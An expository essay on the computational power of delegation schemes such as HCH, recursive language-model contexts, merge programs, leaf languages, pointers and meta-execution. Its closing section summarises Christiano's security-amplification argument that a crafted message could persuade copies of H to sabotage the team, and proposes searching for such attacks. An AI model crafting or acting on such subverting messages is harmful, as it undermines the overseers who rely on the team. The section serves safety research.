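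Developers of language models face a similar choice. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context*. When a task needs more, the model can summarise its work so far and continue from the summary, which corresponds to a worker's notes. Alternatively, it can hand part of the task to a copy of itself that starts with an empty context, which corresponds to a sub-call.

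Yang and colleagues compare these arrangements. In their *recursive model*, a language model can write a call, which pauses the current context and opens a new one containing only the sub-question. When the new context returns an answer, the system deletes the rest of it and adds the answer to the context that made the call. Let *S* be the length of the longest context, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that the model processes). *S* must be at least the length *n* of the input. Up to constant factors in *S*, they prove the following:

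| Arrangement | What it can solve with contexts of length *S* | If *S* is polynomial in *n* |
|---|---|---|
| One context that only grows | Everything solvable in time *S*, and nothing that needs much more than time *S*² | P |
| One context with summaries | Everything solvable with memory *S* | PSPACE |
| Calls nested to a constant depth | Everything solvable with memory *S* | PSPACE |
| Calls nested to any depth | Everything solvable in time 2^O(*S*) | EXP |

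Here 2^O(*S*) means 2 to the power of some constant times *S*. The last three rows are also upper limits, and they hold for a wide range of systems. The surrounding software can edit the text, call tools, or use several models, but no way of managing a single context can solve a problem that needs more than memory *S*, and no system of nested calls can solve one that needs more than time 2^O(*S*). These limits require that, on inputs of length up to *S*, every model and tool be computable in time 2^O(*S*) with memory proportional to *S*. Otherwise a tool could supply the answer to a harder problem. Without this condition, the limits hold relative to the tools as oracles, which is also how they would apply to a human H.

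The third row is compatible with the earlier result that weak HCH with constant depth can only solve the problems in P, though the two appear to conflict. In weak HCH, H works for polynomial time and can therefore make only polynomially many sub-calls. The recursive model limits the size of a context but not how long it runs. A call disappears from the caller's context once it is complete, so the caller can go on making calls for exponentially long without running out of space.

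Yang and colleagues' proof for constant depth uses this freedom to build a chain of workers out of only two levels. The inner context simulates a machine and writes one token for each step. Let *N* be the maximum length of a summary. After 2*N* steps, the inner context writes a summary of the machine's tape and returns it inside an unfinished call. The outer context adds the missing end marker, and this opens a fresh inner context containing only the summary. No context ever grows much beyond 4*N* tokens, and *T* steps of the machine take roughly 1.5 *T* tokens in total. (If the outer context kept a copy of every question it sent, old summaries would fill it up.)

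The recursive model therefore gains its extra power from deeply nested calls in which each caller still has work to do after its call returns. With constant depth, it can do no more than a single context that summarises. The simulation of 2^O(*S*) steps may need calls nested 2^O(*S*) deep, and the number of calls may be doubly exponential in *S* if the system doesn't store answers for reuse. Storing them reduces the running time to 2^O(*S*), but the basic model doesn't include such a store.

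### What a stack adds

The contrast is much older than language models. Cook (1971), in *Characterizations of pushdown machines in terms of time-bounded computers*, studied machines with a limited working memory and a stack of unlimited height. The machine can put a symbol on top of the stack or take the top one off, but it can't read anything underneath. Cook proved that with a working memory of size *S*, where *S* is at least log *n*, such machines solve exactly the problems solvable in time 2^O(*S*).

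The way the machine uses an unlimited stack explains why the stack adds so much, yet no more than this. After the machine puts a symbol on the stack, its behaviour cannot depend on anything below that symbol until it takes the symbol off again. A computer can therefore make a table with one line for each of the 2^O(*S*) possible states of the working memory, and record in each line the state the machine will be in when the symbol comes off. This is the table of short questions that gave the upper limit for weak HCH. Putting a symbol on the stack corresponds to asking a sub-question, and taking it off corresponds to receiving the reply.

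Jones (2001), in *The expressive power of higher-order types*, applied the idea to programming languages. Jones studied programs without "cons", the operation that builds a longer list by putting a new item in front of an existing one. These programs can read the input list but cannot create new lists, so every list they use is what remains of the input after removing zero or more items from the front. If the input has *n* items, each variable therefore has only *n* + 1 possible values. With *v* variables there are at most (*n* + 1)^*v* combinations, which is polynomial in *n*.

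If these programs may use only tail recursion, a computer running them has to remember only the current values of the variables. This takes memory proportional to log *n*, and the programs solve exactly the problems in LOGSPACE, the class defined by that amount of memory. With unrestricted recursion, they solve exactly the problems in P, because a computer can store the answers to the polynomially many different calls in a table.

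Jones gives an example in which the table makes a large difference. A function returns "true" for an empty list. For any other list, it calls itself on the list without its first item, and if the result is "true", it makes the same call again. For a list of 20 items, this makes 2,097,151 calls, but only 21 are different. The program takes exponential time, yet the problem it solves is easy, as with the repeated questions about Rule 110.

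More powerful versions of the language let programs pass functions to other functions. A function that assigns "true" or "false" to each of polynomially many positions contains polynomially many bits of information, about as much as one of H's messages. So the classes for H reappear in Jones's results for second-order programs:

| Programs without "cons" | Tail recursion only | Any recursion |
|---|---|---|
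| First-order (data only) | LOGSPACE | P |
| Second-order (may pass functions on data) | PSPACE | EXP |
| Third-order (may pass functions on such functions) | Exponential memory | Doubly exponential time |

In the first row, tail recursion is weaker if and only if LOGSPACE differs from P, a question that has been open since the early 1970s. Jones, Bhaskar and colleagues could still write only that LOGSPACE is contained in P, without saying that it is smaller. In the second row, whether tail recursion is weaker is the same open question as it is for H.

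The number of calls the recursion may make also matters. In *Subclasses of Ptime interpreted by programming languages*, Bhaskar, Kop and Simonsen limited the running time of Jones's first-order programs but did not restrict their recursion. With polynomial time, the programs solve the problems in LogDCFL. With slightly more than polynomial time, they solve those in NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Both classes lie between LOGSPACE and P. To solve everything in P, the programs may need exponential time.

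Something similar is true of H. Suppose a tree of people can have any depth but makes at most 2^*p* calls, where *p* is polynomial in *n*. To check a claimed answer, we can pick a sub-question near the middle of the tree and split the claim into two smaller ones. The first is that the sub-question has a certain answer, and the second is that if the sub-question has that answer, the original answer is correct. Each smaller claim covers only a fraction of the calls, so after a number of rounds proportional to *p*, each remaining claim covers a single step by H. With some care, no claim rests on more than a few assumed answers. A computer with polynomial memory can try every way of making these splits, one after another, so the tree can solve only problems in PSPACE.

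A chain of workers who pass notes can also solve every problem in PSPACE with exponentially many calls. Combining answers therefore gains nothing over passing notes unless the tree makes more than exponentially many calls or reuses stored answers. The tree for Rule 110 at step 2ⁿ makes more than 3^(2ⁿ) calls, which is far more than exponentially many.

### Loops against recursion when the operations are black boxes

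Paterson and Hewitt (1970), in *Comparative schematology*, found a setting in which recursion can be proved more powerful than loops without assuming anything about complexity classes. They wanted to compare ways of organising a program, but almost any language with arithmetic or lists can imitate all the others by encoding their computations as data. In the abstract of the 1978 reissue, they call such encodings "usually quite unnatural and impossibly inefficient." They therefore left the basic operations and tests unspecified, so a program can apply them but can't be written to rely on what they do.

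On one side of their comparison are *flowcharts*, which have loops, jumps and a fixed number of storage locations, but no stack. Tail-recursive programs are of this kind. As Jones explains, one can replace each call in them with a jump and an assignment of new values to the variables. On the other side is a recursive program that makes two sub-calls and combines the results:

Q(*x*) = true if P(*x*) is true; otherwise Q(*x*0) and Q(*x*1).

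Here *x* is a string of zeros and ones, *x*0 and *x*1 are the same string with one more digit, and P is an unspecified test. Q follows every way of extending *x* and returns "true" if each of them eventually passes the test. If some extension never passes, Q runs forever. Paterson and Hewitt proved that no flowchart can do this for every choice of test. Lynch and Blum (1979), in *A Difference in Expressive Power Between Flowcharts and Recursion Schemes*, strengthened this result by constructing a single test on which every flowchart fails.

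Their proof goes through the flowcharts one by one and chooses part of the test to defeat each of them. Suppose a flowchart with at most *k* boxes and *k* storage locations starts on the empty string, and the test succeeds for exactly the strings of length *g*. All strings of the same length behave in the same way, and so do all strings longer than *g*. That leaves *g* + 2 kinds of string, so the flowchart has at most *k* × (*g* + 2)^*k* distinguishable situations. If it runs for more steps than that, it has returned to an earlier situation and will loop forever, while Q returns "true".

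If the flowchart does stop, it has produced at most one string per step. But there are 2^*g* strings of length *g*, which is more than the number of steps when *g* is large. With *k* = 10, *g* = 64 is enough, since there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ strings and at most 1.6 × 10¹⁹ steps. So there is a string of length 64 that the flowchart never produced, either by itself or as the start of a longer string. Lynch and Blum change the test so that it fails for this string and everything that begins with it. Q now runs forever, but the flowchart stops with the same answer as before, because it never produced any of the strings affected by the change. For the next flowchart, they repeat the construction further down, among strings that the earlier flowcharts did not reach.

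The proof depends on the flowchart being able to add digits to a string but not read or remove them. If it could read and remove digits, it could search all the extensions without a stack, because the digits of the current string record which turns it has taken and which are left to try. Lynch and Blum point out that once the basic operations are powerful enough to encode arbitrary computations, some flowchart can do whatever Q does.

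H's notes are of the more powerful kind, because a worker can write "I have tried the first two branches and still have to try the third", and the next worker can act on it. If the notes could be any length, a chain of workers could pass along the whole stack and do everything a tree can. Only the length of the notes limits the chain, so the unconditional proof does not carry over to H.

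## Combining answers with a simple program

Under the broad reading of Ought's objection, H leaves a *merge program* that combines the answers without anyone reading them. To multiply 351 by 5019, H would ask only for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019 and leave the instruction "add both answers and 5019". The program then does the addition that was the third sub-question in the original method.

Computer scientists have studied such trees since the 1970s. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) describes a machine that can split into several copies at any step. Each copy works on its own, reports "accept" or "reject" to its parent, the machine it split from, and disappears. The parent combines the reports with either AND (all must accept) or OR (one is enough). If we replace each copy with a person who has 15 minutes, we get a tree of people in which each merge program is a single AND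 or OR.

As before, H works in polynomial time, every message is short, and the delegation ends. Unless stated otherwise, each answer is a single bit, where 1 means yes and 0 means no.

### The same merge at every node

Suppose H wants to know about groups of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. H keeps two lists, one of users in the group and one of users outside it. H takes the next user and asks two sub-questions, one with that user added to the first list and one with the user added to the second. Once every user is on a list, the H who receives the lists checks whether the first contains exactly 300 users who are all friends with one another, and replies 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

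The depth of this tree is the number of users, which is polynomial in the length of the input. The people do the same work whichever merge program they use, but the program determines what the tree finds out:

| Merge of two answers | Result | What the tree can find out | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 if at least one answer is 1 | Is there such a group? | NP |
| AND | 1 if both answers are 1 | Is there no such group? (H reverses the replies at the bottom) | coNP |
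| XOR | 1 if exactly one answer is 1 | Is the number of such groups odd? | ⊕P |
| Sum | The two answers added together | How many such groups are there? | #P |
| NAND | 0 if both answers are 1, otherwise 1 | Can the player to move win a game such as Hex? | PSPACE |

With OR, the top answer is 1 exactly when someone at the bottom replies 1. The choices that lead to that person form a solution that a computer can check, so the tree solves the problems in NP. With AND, a single 0 at the bottom is a counterexample that makes the top answer 0, so the tree solves the problems in coNP, which are the NP problems with yes and no exchanged.

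XOR gives ⊕P, or "parity P", the class of problems that ask whether the number of solutions is odd. Parity is sometimes enough to tell whether any solution exists. In *On the construction of parallel computers from various bases of Boolean functions*, Goldschlager and Parberry (1982) give the example of checking whether two tournaments have the same results except for the players' names, where everyone plays everyone else once and no match is a draw. The number of ways to match up the names so that the results agree is always either zero or odd, so its parity answers the question.

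Adding the answers gives #P, a class of counting problems rather than yes-or-no problems. The count is at most 2 to the power of the depth, so it has only polynomially many digits and fits in a message.

NAND matches the basic rule of many two-player games, that the player to move wins unless every move leads to a position from which the opponent wins. If there are more than two moves, H needs a few extra levels to combine the answers. Chandra and colleagues proved that trees of polynomial depth with AND and OR solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. NAND can replace both, because NAND of an answer with itself reverses the answer, and NAND and reversal together give AND and OR.

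Goldschlager and Parberry classified all 16 ways to merge two one-bit answers. Six use at most one of the answers, so only one path through the tree matters, and the tree solves the problems in P. OR gives NP, AND gives coNP, and XOR and its negation give ⊕P. The remaining six, including NAND, give PSPACE.

These six merges are the only ones that are neither monotone nor linear. A merge is *monotone* if changing an answer from 0 to 1 never changes the result from 1 to 0. It is *linear* if changing a particular answer either always changes the result or never does. AND and OR are monotone, and XOR is linear. When H may choose from several merges, the tree also reaches PSPACE if the selection contains both AND and OR, or if it contains one merge that isn't linear and one that isn't monotone, such as AND and XOR.

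### Unlimited depth

If the tree may have any depth, OR, AND and XOR each reach PSPACE, because tail recursion is a special case of all three. Each can return a sub-question's answer unchanged. With OR or AND, H asks the same sub-question twice, and with XOR, H adds a second sub-question whose answer is 0.

They can't do more either. With OR, the original question gets the answer 1 exactly if some chain of sub-questions leads from it to a question that H answers directly with 1. If there are about 2^*m* possible questions, the shortest such chain has at most about 2^*m* links. A computer can search for one by repeated halving, trying every question as the midpoint. It stores one midpoint of length *m* for each of about *m* halvings, so it needs roughly *m*² bits of memory. The same method works for AND, where the computer searches for a chain that leads to a 0, and for XOR, where it computes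 whether the number of chains that lead to a 1 is odd.

Goldschlager and Parberry used this method to show that a computer can evaluate an electronic circuit of *n* gates with memory proportional to (log *n*)² if the gates are all OR, all AND, or all XOR. The result also applies to delegation because an unlimited tree is in effect a circuit with one gate for every short question.

The sum doesn't work with unlimited depth. If each H asks the same sub-question twice and adds the answers, the result doubles at every level. After 2ⁿ levels it has about 2ⁿ binary digits, which is too long for a message.

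AND and OR together reach EXP. Chandra and colleagues proved this in terms of alternating machines, which, with polynomial memory, solve exactly the problems that ordinary machines solve in exponential time. Rule 110 illustrates why. A cell becomes 1 after the patterns 110, 101, 011, 010 and 001. So the answer to "Is cell *j* a 1 at step *t*?" is yes if, for at least one of these patterns, all three cells had the required values at step *t* − 1. This is an OR of five ANDs. The tree also needs to ask "Is cell *j* a 0?", because AND and OR can't reverse an answer. That question is an OR of three ANDs, one for each of the other patterns.

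The same method works for a Turing machine, with a longer list. To find out whether the machine accepts, H also has to find the head. Hubinger's strategy for weak HCH avoided this search, but OR makes it easy. H asks one person whether the machine accepts with its head in the left half of the tape and another whether it accepts with its head in the right half, and the people who receive these questions divide each half again.

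Asking about both 1 and 0 is one case of a general method for avoiding NOT. Chandra and colleagues' machine tracks whether it has passed an odd number of negations. If it has, it swaps AND with OR and "accept" with "reject". In a tree of people, each question would include a note on whether to give the opposite answer. This takes no more time or memory than using NOT.

### Rule 110 without a reader

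H can also use the rule itself as the merge program. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the answers for the left, centre and right cells at the previous step. The new value of the centre cell is

(*b* XOR *c*) OR (NOT *a* AND *c*).

For example, the pattern 110 gives 1 because *b* XOR *c* is 1. For 011, *b* XOR *c* is 0, but *a* is 0 and *c* is 1, so the second part makes the result 1. For 111, both parts are 0, so the result is 0.

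Finding cell 4 at step 3 in the earlier example again takes 40 calls to H. Thirteen people write three sub-questions each and leave, and 27 people read a cell off the starting row. The program runs 13 times, and in the last run it receives 1, 1 and 1 and returns 0. Every answer is the same as when people combined the sub-answers, but no person has read any of the answers.

The class is still EXP when the program merges answers with Rule 110. If the centre cell is 1, Rule 110 gives 0 when both neighbours are 1 and gives 1 otherwise, which is NAND of the neighbours. H can turn the merge into NAND by choosing a middle sub-question whose answer is always 1. NAND can replace AND and OR, so the Rule 110 merge alone can do everything they can do together. It can't do more, because H and the program together are still a polynomial-time procedure, and a computer can fill in the table of all short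 questions as before.

Hubinger's strategy also works with merge programs after a small change. Without reading answers, H can't work out which way the head moved before asking about the symbol *j* places from it. But the head moves by at most one cell, so H can ask about positions *j* − 1, *j* and *j* + 1 at once, and the program uses the relevant answer. This takes four sub-questions instead of two.

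So under the broad reading, Ought's sentence is false as a claim about which problems the tree can solve in the worst case. It is roughly true for programs that can combine answers using only OR, only AND or only XOR, since these can solve no more than tail recursion can. Allowing a second kind of operation removes this limit.

### Judging the answers before they arrive

For some tasks, the merge program is obvious. Yang and colleagues describe a system for proving theorems in which a *prover* attempts several proofs and a *verifier* checks each one. If a proof is incomplete, the verifier lists the statements still to be proved and sends each to a prover. A prover succeeds if any of its attempts passes (an OR). An incomplete proof passes if all its remaining statements have proofs (an AND). Someone who understands what a proof is can write both rules before seeing any proof.

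Other tasks are harder, such as one of Ought's examples, analysing the pros and cons of two products. Suppose H asks for an assessment of each product and then has to recommend one. If the assessments are scores from 0 to 1,023 and the higher score should win, a one-line program can pick the product. But H may need to read both assessments to tell which product is better, and may not be able to state a general rule for choosing.

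H could then consider every possible pair of assessments in advance, write down a verdict for each, and let the program select the verdict for the pair it receives. This is a form of *guess and check*. Each assessment is 10 bits long, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 pairs. At 15 minutes per pair, judging them all would take H almost 30 years of uninterrupted work, whereas an H who could read the answers would need only 15 minutes.

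No single person has to do all this judging. H can ask three sub-questions:

1. What is the first digit of the first score (written in binary)?
2. What would the verdict be if this digit were 0?
3. What would the verdict be if this digit were 1?

The program reads the first answer and returns either the second or the third. Whoever receives the second or third sub-question does the same with the next digit. After 20 levels, each H has a complete pair of hypothetical scores and can judge it directly.

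Any session in which H reads answers can be divided up in this way, even if each question depends on the previous answer. At each level, H knows the hypothetical bits so far and can work out the next question from them. If the answers in a session contain *r* bits in total, the session becomes *r* levels of the tree. Since *r* is polynomial in *n*, a tree of polynomial depth still has polynomial depth after this change, so the tree still reaches PSPACE with polynomial depth and EXP with no depth limit. H can be a black box, because the method only requires showing H possible answers.

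The drawback is the number of people required. One session becomes up to 2^*r* judgements, nearly all of them about answers that are never given. Written answers would require far more judgements, because there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ possible strings of just ten lower-case letters, and a useful assessment would be longer.

H also loses the ability to choose a question based on an earlier answer. Suppose the second question depends on a 10-bit answer to the first. An H who reads answers asks two questions. Under the restriction, H has to prepare a version of the second question for each of the 1,024 possible answers, and the tree must answer all of them even though only one is needed.

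Hubinger's strategy required preparing for only three possibilities. The halving strategy for a ring of 100 cells would require preparing for far more, because H can't ask about the second half of the computation without reading the halfway row. Guess and check instead uses questions of the form "Does row X turn into row Y after 2¹⁰⁰ steps?" The answer is yes if, for some halfway row Z, X turns into Z in 2⁹⁹ steps and Z turns into Y in another 2⁹⁹. This is an OR over all 2¹⁰⁰ possible rows Z, with an AND of two questions for each.

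The OR takes 100 levels and the AND takes one, and H has to repeat this for all 100 halvings, so the tree has 10,100 levels below the top instead of 100. That is still polynomial, but the number of single steps that people have to check rises from 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, to 2¹⁰¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰⁴⁰. Both numbers are exponential in a polynomial, so the difference doesn't change the complexity class.

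### How little the program has to do

When OR, AND, XOR or the sum combines several answers, the grouping doesn't matter. For example, (*x* OR *y*) OR *z* is the same as *x* OR (*y* OR *z*). The result therefore depends only on the list of replies at the bottom of the tree, not on the tree's shape. With NAND, the grouping can change the result. (1 NAND 1) NAND 0 is 1, but 1 NAND (1 NAND 0) is 0.

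If answers are one bit, a merge has to be sensitive to grouping to reach PSPACE, unless some of the classes in the first table are equal. When answers can have more than two values, a merge can reach PSPACE without being sensitive to grouping.

Complexity theorists study such merges as *leaf languages*, which are tests applied to the list of replies at the bottom of a tree of polynomial depth. Vollmer surveys the results in *A Generalized Quantifier Concept in Computational Complexity Theory*. The people's work is needed only if the test is simple. If the test may take time polynomial in the length of the list, the tree solves all of EXP, but the list is exponentially long, so the program could do the whole computation by itself.

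Hertrampf and colleagues proved in 1993 that a very simple test is enough for PSPACE. Each reply is now an instruction for rearranging five cups in a row, and the merge program joins two instructions by carrying out the left one and then the right one. The grouping doesn't affect the final order of the cups as long as the sequence of instructions is the same. "No" means leaving the cups alone, and "yes" means moving every cup one place to the right, with the last cup going to the front.

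The proof, which uses a method by David Barrington, imitates NOR, a merge that gives 1 only if both answers are 0. Like NAND, NOR can replace AND and OR. It needs five fixed rearrangements:

- *b* exchanges the cups in places 2 and 3, and those in places 4 and 5.
- *c* moves the cups from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 3, 3 to 5, and 5 to 1.
- *d* moves them from 2 to 4, 4 to 3, and 3 to 2.
- *e* moves them from 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 to 3.
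- *f* moves them from 1 to 5, 5 to 2, and 2 to 1.

To combine the answers *x* and *y*, the tree carries out *b*, then *x* four times, *c*, *y* four times, *d*, *x*, *e*, *y* and *f*. Suppose there is a ball under the first cup. The table gives its place after each stage:

| *x* | *y* | *b* | *x* four times | *c* | *y* four times | *d* | *x* | *e* | *y* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
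| no | no | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| yes | no | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The ball moves to place 2 if both answers are "no", and otherwise it returns to place 1. The other four cups behave in the same way, so the whole sequence means "yes" if both answers are "no", and "no" in the other three cases. The result is the same kind of answer as *x* and *y*, so the tree can use it as part of a longer sequence. Adding one instruction that does nothing brings the sequence to 16 parts, so four levels of joining replace one NOR. A tree of NORs with *D* levels becomes a list of 16^*D* instructions, and people only need to divide the questions and supply the instructions at the bottom.

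This result also shortens the notes that workers in a chain pass to one another, which could have polynomial length in the earlier version. Cai and Furst studied chains in which each worker knows the original question and their own number in the line, but receives only a fixed number of bits from the previous worker. Vollmer calls these *bottleneck machines*. Three bits are enough for all of PSPACE. Each worker uses their number to work out one instruction for the cups, moves the ball accordingly, and uses the three bits to tell the next worker which of the five places it is in. At the end, the ball is in place 2 if the answer is yes and in place 1 if it is no.

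Hertrampf and colleagues showed that each worker's job can be simpler still. If a worker receives a full record of one path through the tree, they only have to check it and update the bits, which a circuit with a fixed number of layers of gates can do. But if we translate the guess-and-check tree for the ring of 100 cells into instructions for cups, the line has more than 10¹²⁰⁰⁰ workers, compared with about 10³⁰ when each worker passed on the whole row.

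The number five matters because the rearrangements of five cups form a group that is not *solvable*, while those of four or fewer form solvable groups. A group is a collection of reversible operations, and it is solvable if one can build it up in stages from groups in which the order of the operations doesn't matter. *Groups with ALOGTIME-hard word problems and PSPACE-complete compressed word problems* (2019) states the general result that joining operations from any finite group that is not solvable gives PSPACE.

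Merges of this kind whose groups are all solvable can solve only the problems in a class called MOD-PH. These are the problems that a tree can solve when each level computes an OR, an AND or a count modulo a fixed number, and the type of level changes only a fixed number of times on the way down. If the merge can't count modulo any number, the levels can only be ORs and ANDs, and the class is the polynomial hierarchy. A typical problem in that class is whether some plan works whatever happens, which takes an OR over plans followed by an AND over events.

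Two bits are therefore too few for the chain of workers, unless MOD-PH equals PSPACE. They distinguish only four places for the ball, and every group of rearrangements of four places is solvable.

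## Message size and pointers to stored data

The theorems about weak HCH allow messages of any polynomial length and assume that H has time to read them, but real workers have a fixed amount of time. Someone who reads one item per second can read 900 items in 15 minutes and would need more than 11 days to read a million. A computer can sort a million items in under a second, but Ought points out that a team that passes on all its information explicitly can't sort them at all, because the list is too long to give to the first worker.

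Adding workers doesn't help, because the first one would have to copy parts of the list into the sub-questions. The sorted list would also be too long for anyone to write in a reply.

### Referring to data without reading it

Ought's solution is to let messages contain *pointers*, which are short names for stored data. H can write "What is [300] * [5019]?", and the next worker sees only "What is #1 * #2?", which would look the same if both numbers had a million digits. This worker can ask someone "Is #1 equal to 1?" without learning what #1 is, or can expand #2 and see 5019.

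A book can be stored as a *linked list*, in which each piece contains a little text and a pointer to the next. A worker at first sees only "Summarize the book #1". Expanding #1 reveals the first sentence and the pointer #2, expanding #2 reveals the next sentence and #3, and so on. The worker can stop at any pointer and hand the rest of the book to someone else by passing that pointer on.

Pointers also make it possible to sort the million items. H receives "Sort the list #1", asks one person to divide it into two halves and two others to sort these, and gives the sorted halves to a fourth person to merge. That person looks only at the first item of each half, takes the smaller one, and asks someone else to merge the rest. If the answer is the pointer #5, the fourth person replies with "the list that starts with this item and continues with #5". The halving goes about 20 levels deep, and merging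 takes up to a million steps at each level. About 20 million people therefore compare two items each, and a similar number help to divide the lists.

The data behind a pointer never changes. To correct the first sentence of the book, H creates a new first piece that points to the old second piece, and anyone using the old version still has it. Ought chose this rule because it keeps H's task simple: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." If workers could change each other's data, they would also have to think about other workers in distant parts of the tree.

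Hidden data also makes stored answers much more useful. To find the length of a list, a worker asks whether it is empty. If it is, the worker replies 0. If not, the worker asks for the length of the list without its first item and adds 1. No one ever looks at the items. Once the system has recorded what H does in these two cases, it can find the length of any list without asking H again.

Strong HCH also has pointers to agents. After asking someone about the size of an American football field, H can ask the same agent "What about a soccer field?" without explaining the question again. Nobody can store a person's state of mind and restart it later, so Ought would give the follow-up question to a new worker along with the first worker's notes. Agents can also hold data. paulfchristiano (2019), in *Capability amplification*, proposed letting agents build a data structure out of other agents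 and pass on a pointer to its root. (This is the username of Paul Christiano.)

### Strong HCH and every decidable problem

A problem is *decidable* if some program always stops with the right answer, however much time and memory it needs. Telling whether any given program will ever stop is not a decidable problem. Hubinger proved in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* that strong HCH can solve every decidable problem.

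In the proof, each H carries out one step of a Turing machine, as in the original proof for weak HCH, but the tape is now accessed through pointers. Ought suggests storing it as a doubly linked list, in which each cell points to both of its neighbours. Hubinger divides the tape at the head and uses one pointer for the left part and another for the right.

This division matters if stored data can't change. Rewriting one cell of an undivided list would require a new version of that cell, then of the neighbours that point to it, and so on to both ends of the tape. After the division, each part needs only pointers that lead away from the head, and H can replace the cell nearest the head without changing the rest.

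For example, the earlier machine that adds 1 to a binary number passes through these messages when the input is 11. Each list starts with the cell nearest the head.

| Worker | State | Symbol under the head | List on the left | List on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | carrying | 1 | 1 | empty |
| 2 | carrying | 1 | empty | 0 |
| 3 | carrying | blank | empty | 0, 0 |

To write 0 and move left, the first worker puts the 0 at the front of the right-hand list and takes the first symbol off the left-hand list, which becomes the symbol under the head. The second worker also writes 0 and moves left, but the left-hand list is now empty, so the worker puts a blank under the head. The third worker writes 1 and stops, which leaves 100 on the tape.

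Each worker handles a state, a symbol and two pointers, even if the tape has 10³⁰ cells. H therefore needs only enough time to copy the original problem and look up one step. If the machine always stops, an optimal model gives the right answer, by the step-by-step argument from weak HCH. As long as H is a polynomial-time procedure and the delegation always ends, an ordinary computer with enough memory could run the whole tree, so strong HCH can't solve undecidable problems.

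Pointer names can stay short because each needs to be unique only within one message, and the system keeps track of what each name refers to. If H had to write out an address for every piece of data, addresses of polynomial length could distinguish only exponentially many pieces, and some decidable problems need more pieces than that.

The table of short questions that limits weak HCH to EXP no longer works. The answer to a short question like "What is the length of list #1?" now depends on the list, so one line in the table is not enough.

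Strong HCH is also provably more powerful than weak HCH, whereas the gap between tail recursion and a full tree depends on PSPACE and EXP being different. For example, no computer can decide in exponential time whether a program of length *n* stops within 2^(2ⁿ) steps, but a team with pointers can decide this by running the program for that many steps.

### Storing the unfinished work

In Hubinger's proof for strong HCH, every worker returns the next worker's answer unchanged. So the proof uses only tail recursion, and a chain of workers who pass on pointers can also solve every decidable problem.

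We can turn any tree into such a chain by storing the unfinished work as data. Suppose H wants cell 4 at step 3 under Rule 110, which requires cells 3, 4 and 5 at step 2. H stores note #1, with instructions for what to do once cell 3 is known, and passes on the task "Find cell 3 at step 2, then continue with #1." The next worker needs three cells at step 1 and stores a new note that ends with a pointer to #1. The notes form a list, and whoever finds a value opens the note at the front and continues from there.

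In this example, the list never contains more than three notes. At step 2¹⁰⁰ it would contain about 10³⁰ notes, but each worker would still see only the first. Without pointers, each worker would have to read and copy the entire list.

The example takes 79 workers. Twenty-seven each read one cell from the starting row, and each of the other 13 questions needs four workers, one to begin it and one after each of the three replies. The total is the same if a new worker is brought in after every sub-call.

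With pointers, the team can solve the same problems whether people read the answers, a program combines them using only OR, or each worker returns an answer unchanged. Ought objected to merge programs before it introduced pointers. Once pointers are available, restricting the team to tail recursion doesn't exclude any decidable problem.

The chain can still be far slower, because only one person works at a time. A tree in which everyone asks all three sub-questions at once needs 41 rounds of work to find a cell at step 20, while the chain needs more than ten billion.

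### Splitting up H's own decisions

Pointers let H avoid reading the data, but H still reads the question and decides what to do. *Meta-execution* divides up this decision too. Whenever the system would show H a question, it instead gives a second team the question "What action should we take in context #1?" Here #1 is a pointer to the original question, which is stored in pieces.

In Ought's example, the pointer #1 refers to "The question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". #2 is a word that starts with the letter #4, and #4 is "R". A worker who follows these pointers learns one letter. Other workers find the rest of the word "Read", another works out that the question asks for an explanation, and so on until the team agrees on an action, such as asking a particular sub-question. The original team then carries out this action.

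Under meta-execution, a tree of people makes each decision that one person used to make. If a typical decision takes 100 people, a job with 1,000 decisions takes 100,000 people, and applying meta-execution again takes ten million. Meta-execution uses these extra people so that H never has to see a complicated message. It doesn't increase the range of problems that the team can solve in principle, since strong HCH already solves every decidable problem.

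### How much H should see

A *high-bandwidth* H reads as much of the task as it can in the time allowed, perhaps 15 minutes or a day, and can use everything a person normally knows about such tasks. A *low-bandwidth* H sees only messages from a small, fixed set. It can pass on pointers to larger data but can't view that data as a whole.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano argues for low bandwidth because some messages may make H stop cooperating. A clever argument might, for example, convince H to sabotage the team. If one copy of H misbehaves at random once in a million days, the rest of the group can outvote it, but if ten copies read the same misleading argument, all ten will probably fall for it. Christiano calls such a message an *attack* and hopes that attacks need some minimum complexity, so that H is safe if every message is simpler than that.

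To measure complexity, Christiano imagines asking someone to make up a query at random. A query Q that comes up with probability µ(Q) has complexity −log µ(Q), so less likely queries count as more complex. Half the time, the person first picks a random query and then picks one of the sub-queries that would come up in answering it.

Suppose each query leads to N sub-queries. If a sub-query can come from many different queries, each of them contributes to its probability:

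µ(sub-query) > (sum of µ over all the queries that lead to it) / 2N.

The sub-query is therefore simpler than the original query if the original makes up at most 1/(2N) of that sum. For N = 16 this is 1/32, so the sub-query has to leave out about 5 bits of information about where it came from. Pointers help to leave this information out. A person who receives "When did #1 happen?" can't tell whether it came from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu.

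Christiano doubts that this definition is right, and it doesn't show that the simplest attack is more complex than the messages H needs, but it does suggest a test. One person who tries a query every 30 seconds gets through about 200,000 in a working year, so 10⁸ queries would take 500 person-years. People deliberately looking for attacks might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so the test could take far fewer person-years. Christiano feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, and doesn't know where between those numbers attacks would begin. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ two-word phrases and 10²⁸ seven-word phrases.

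A set of that size is more than enough for running algorithms. An H who applies Rule 110 to stored cells has to recognise only eight patterns, and Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine. It is much less certain that such an H could find the right algorithm, and the team would lose abilities that depend on seeing the whole task, such as translating a sentence well.

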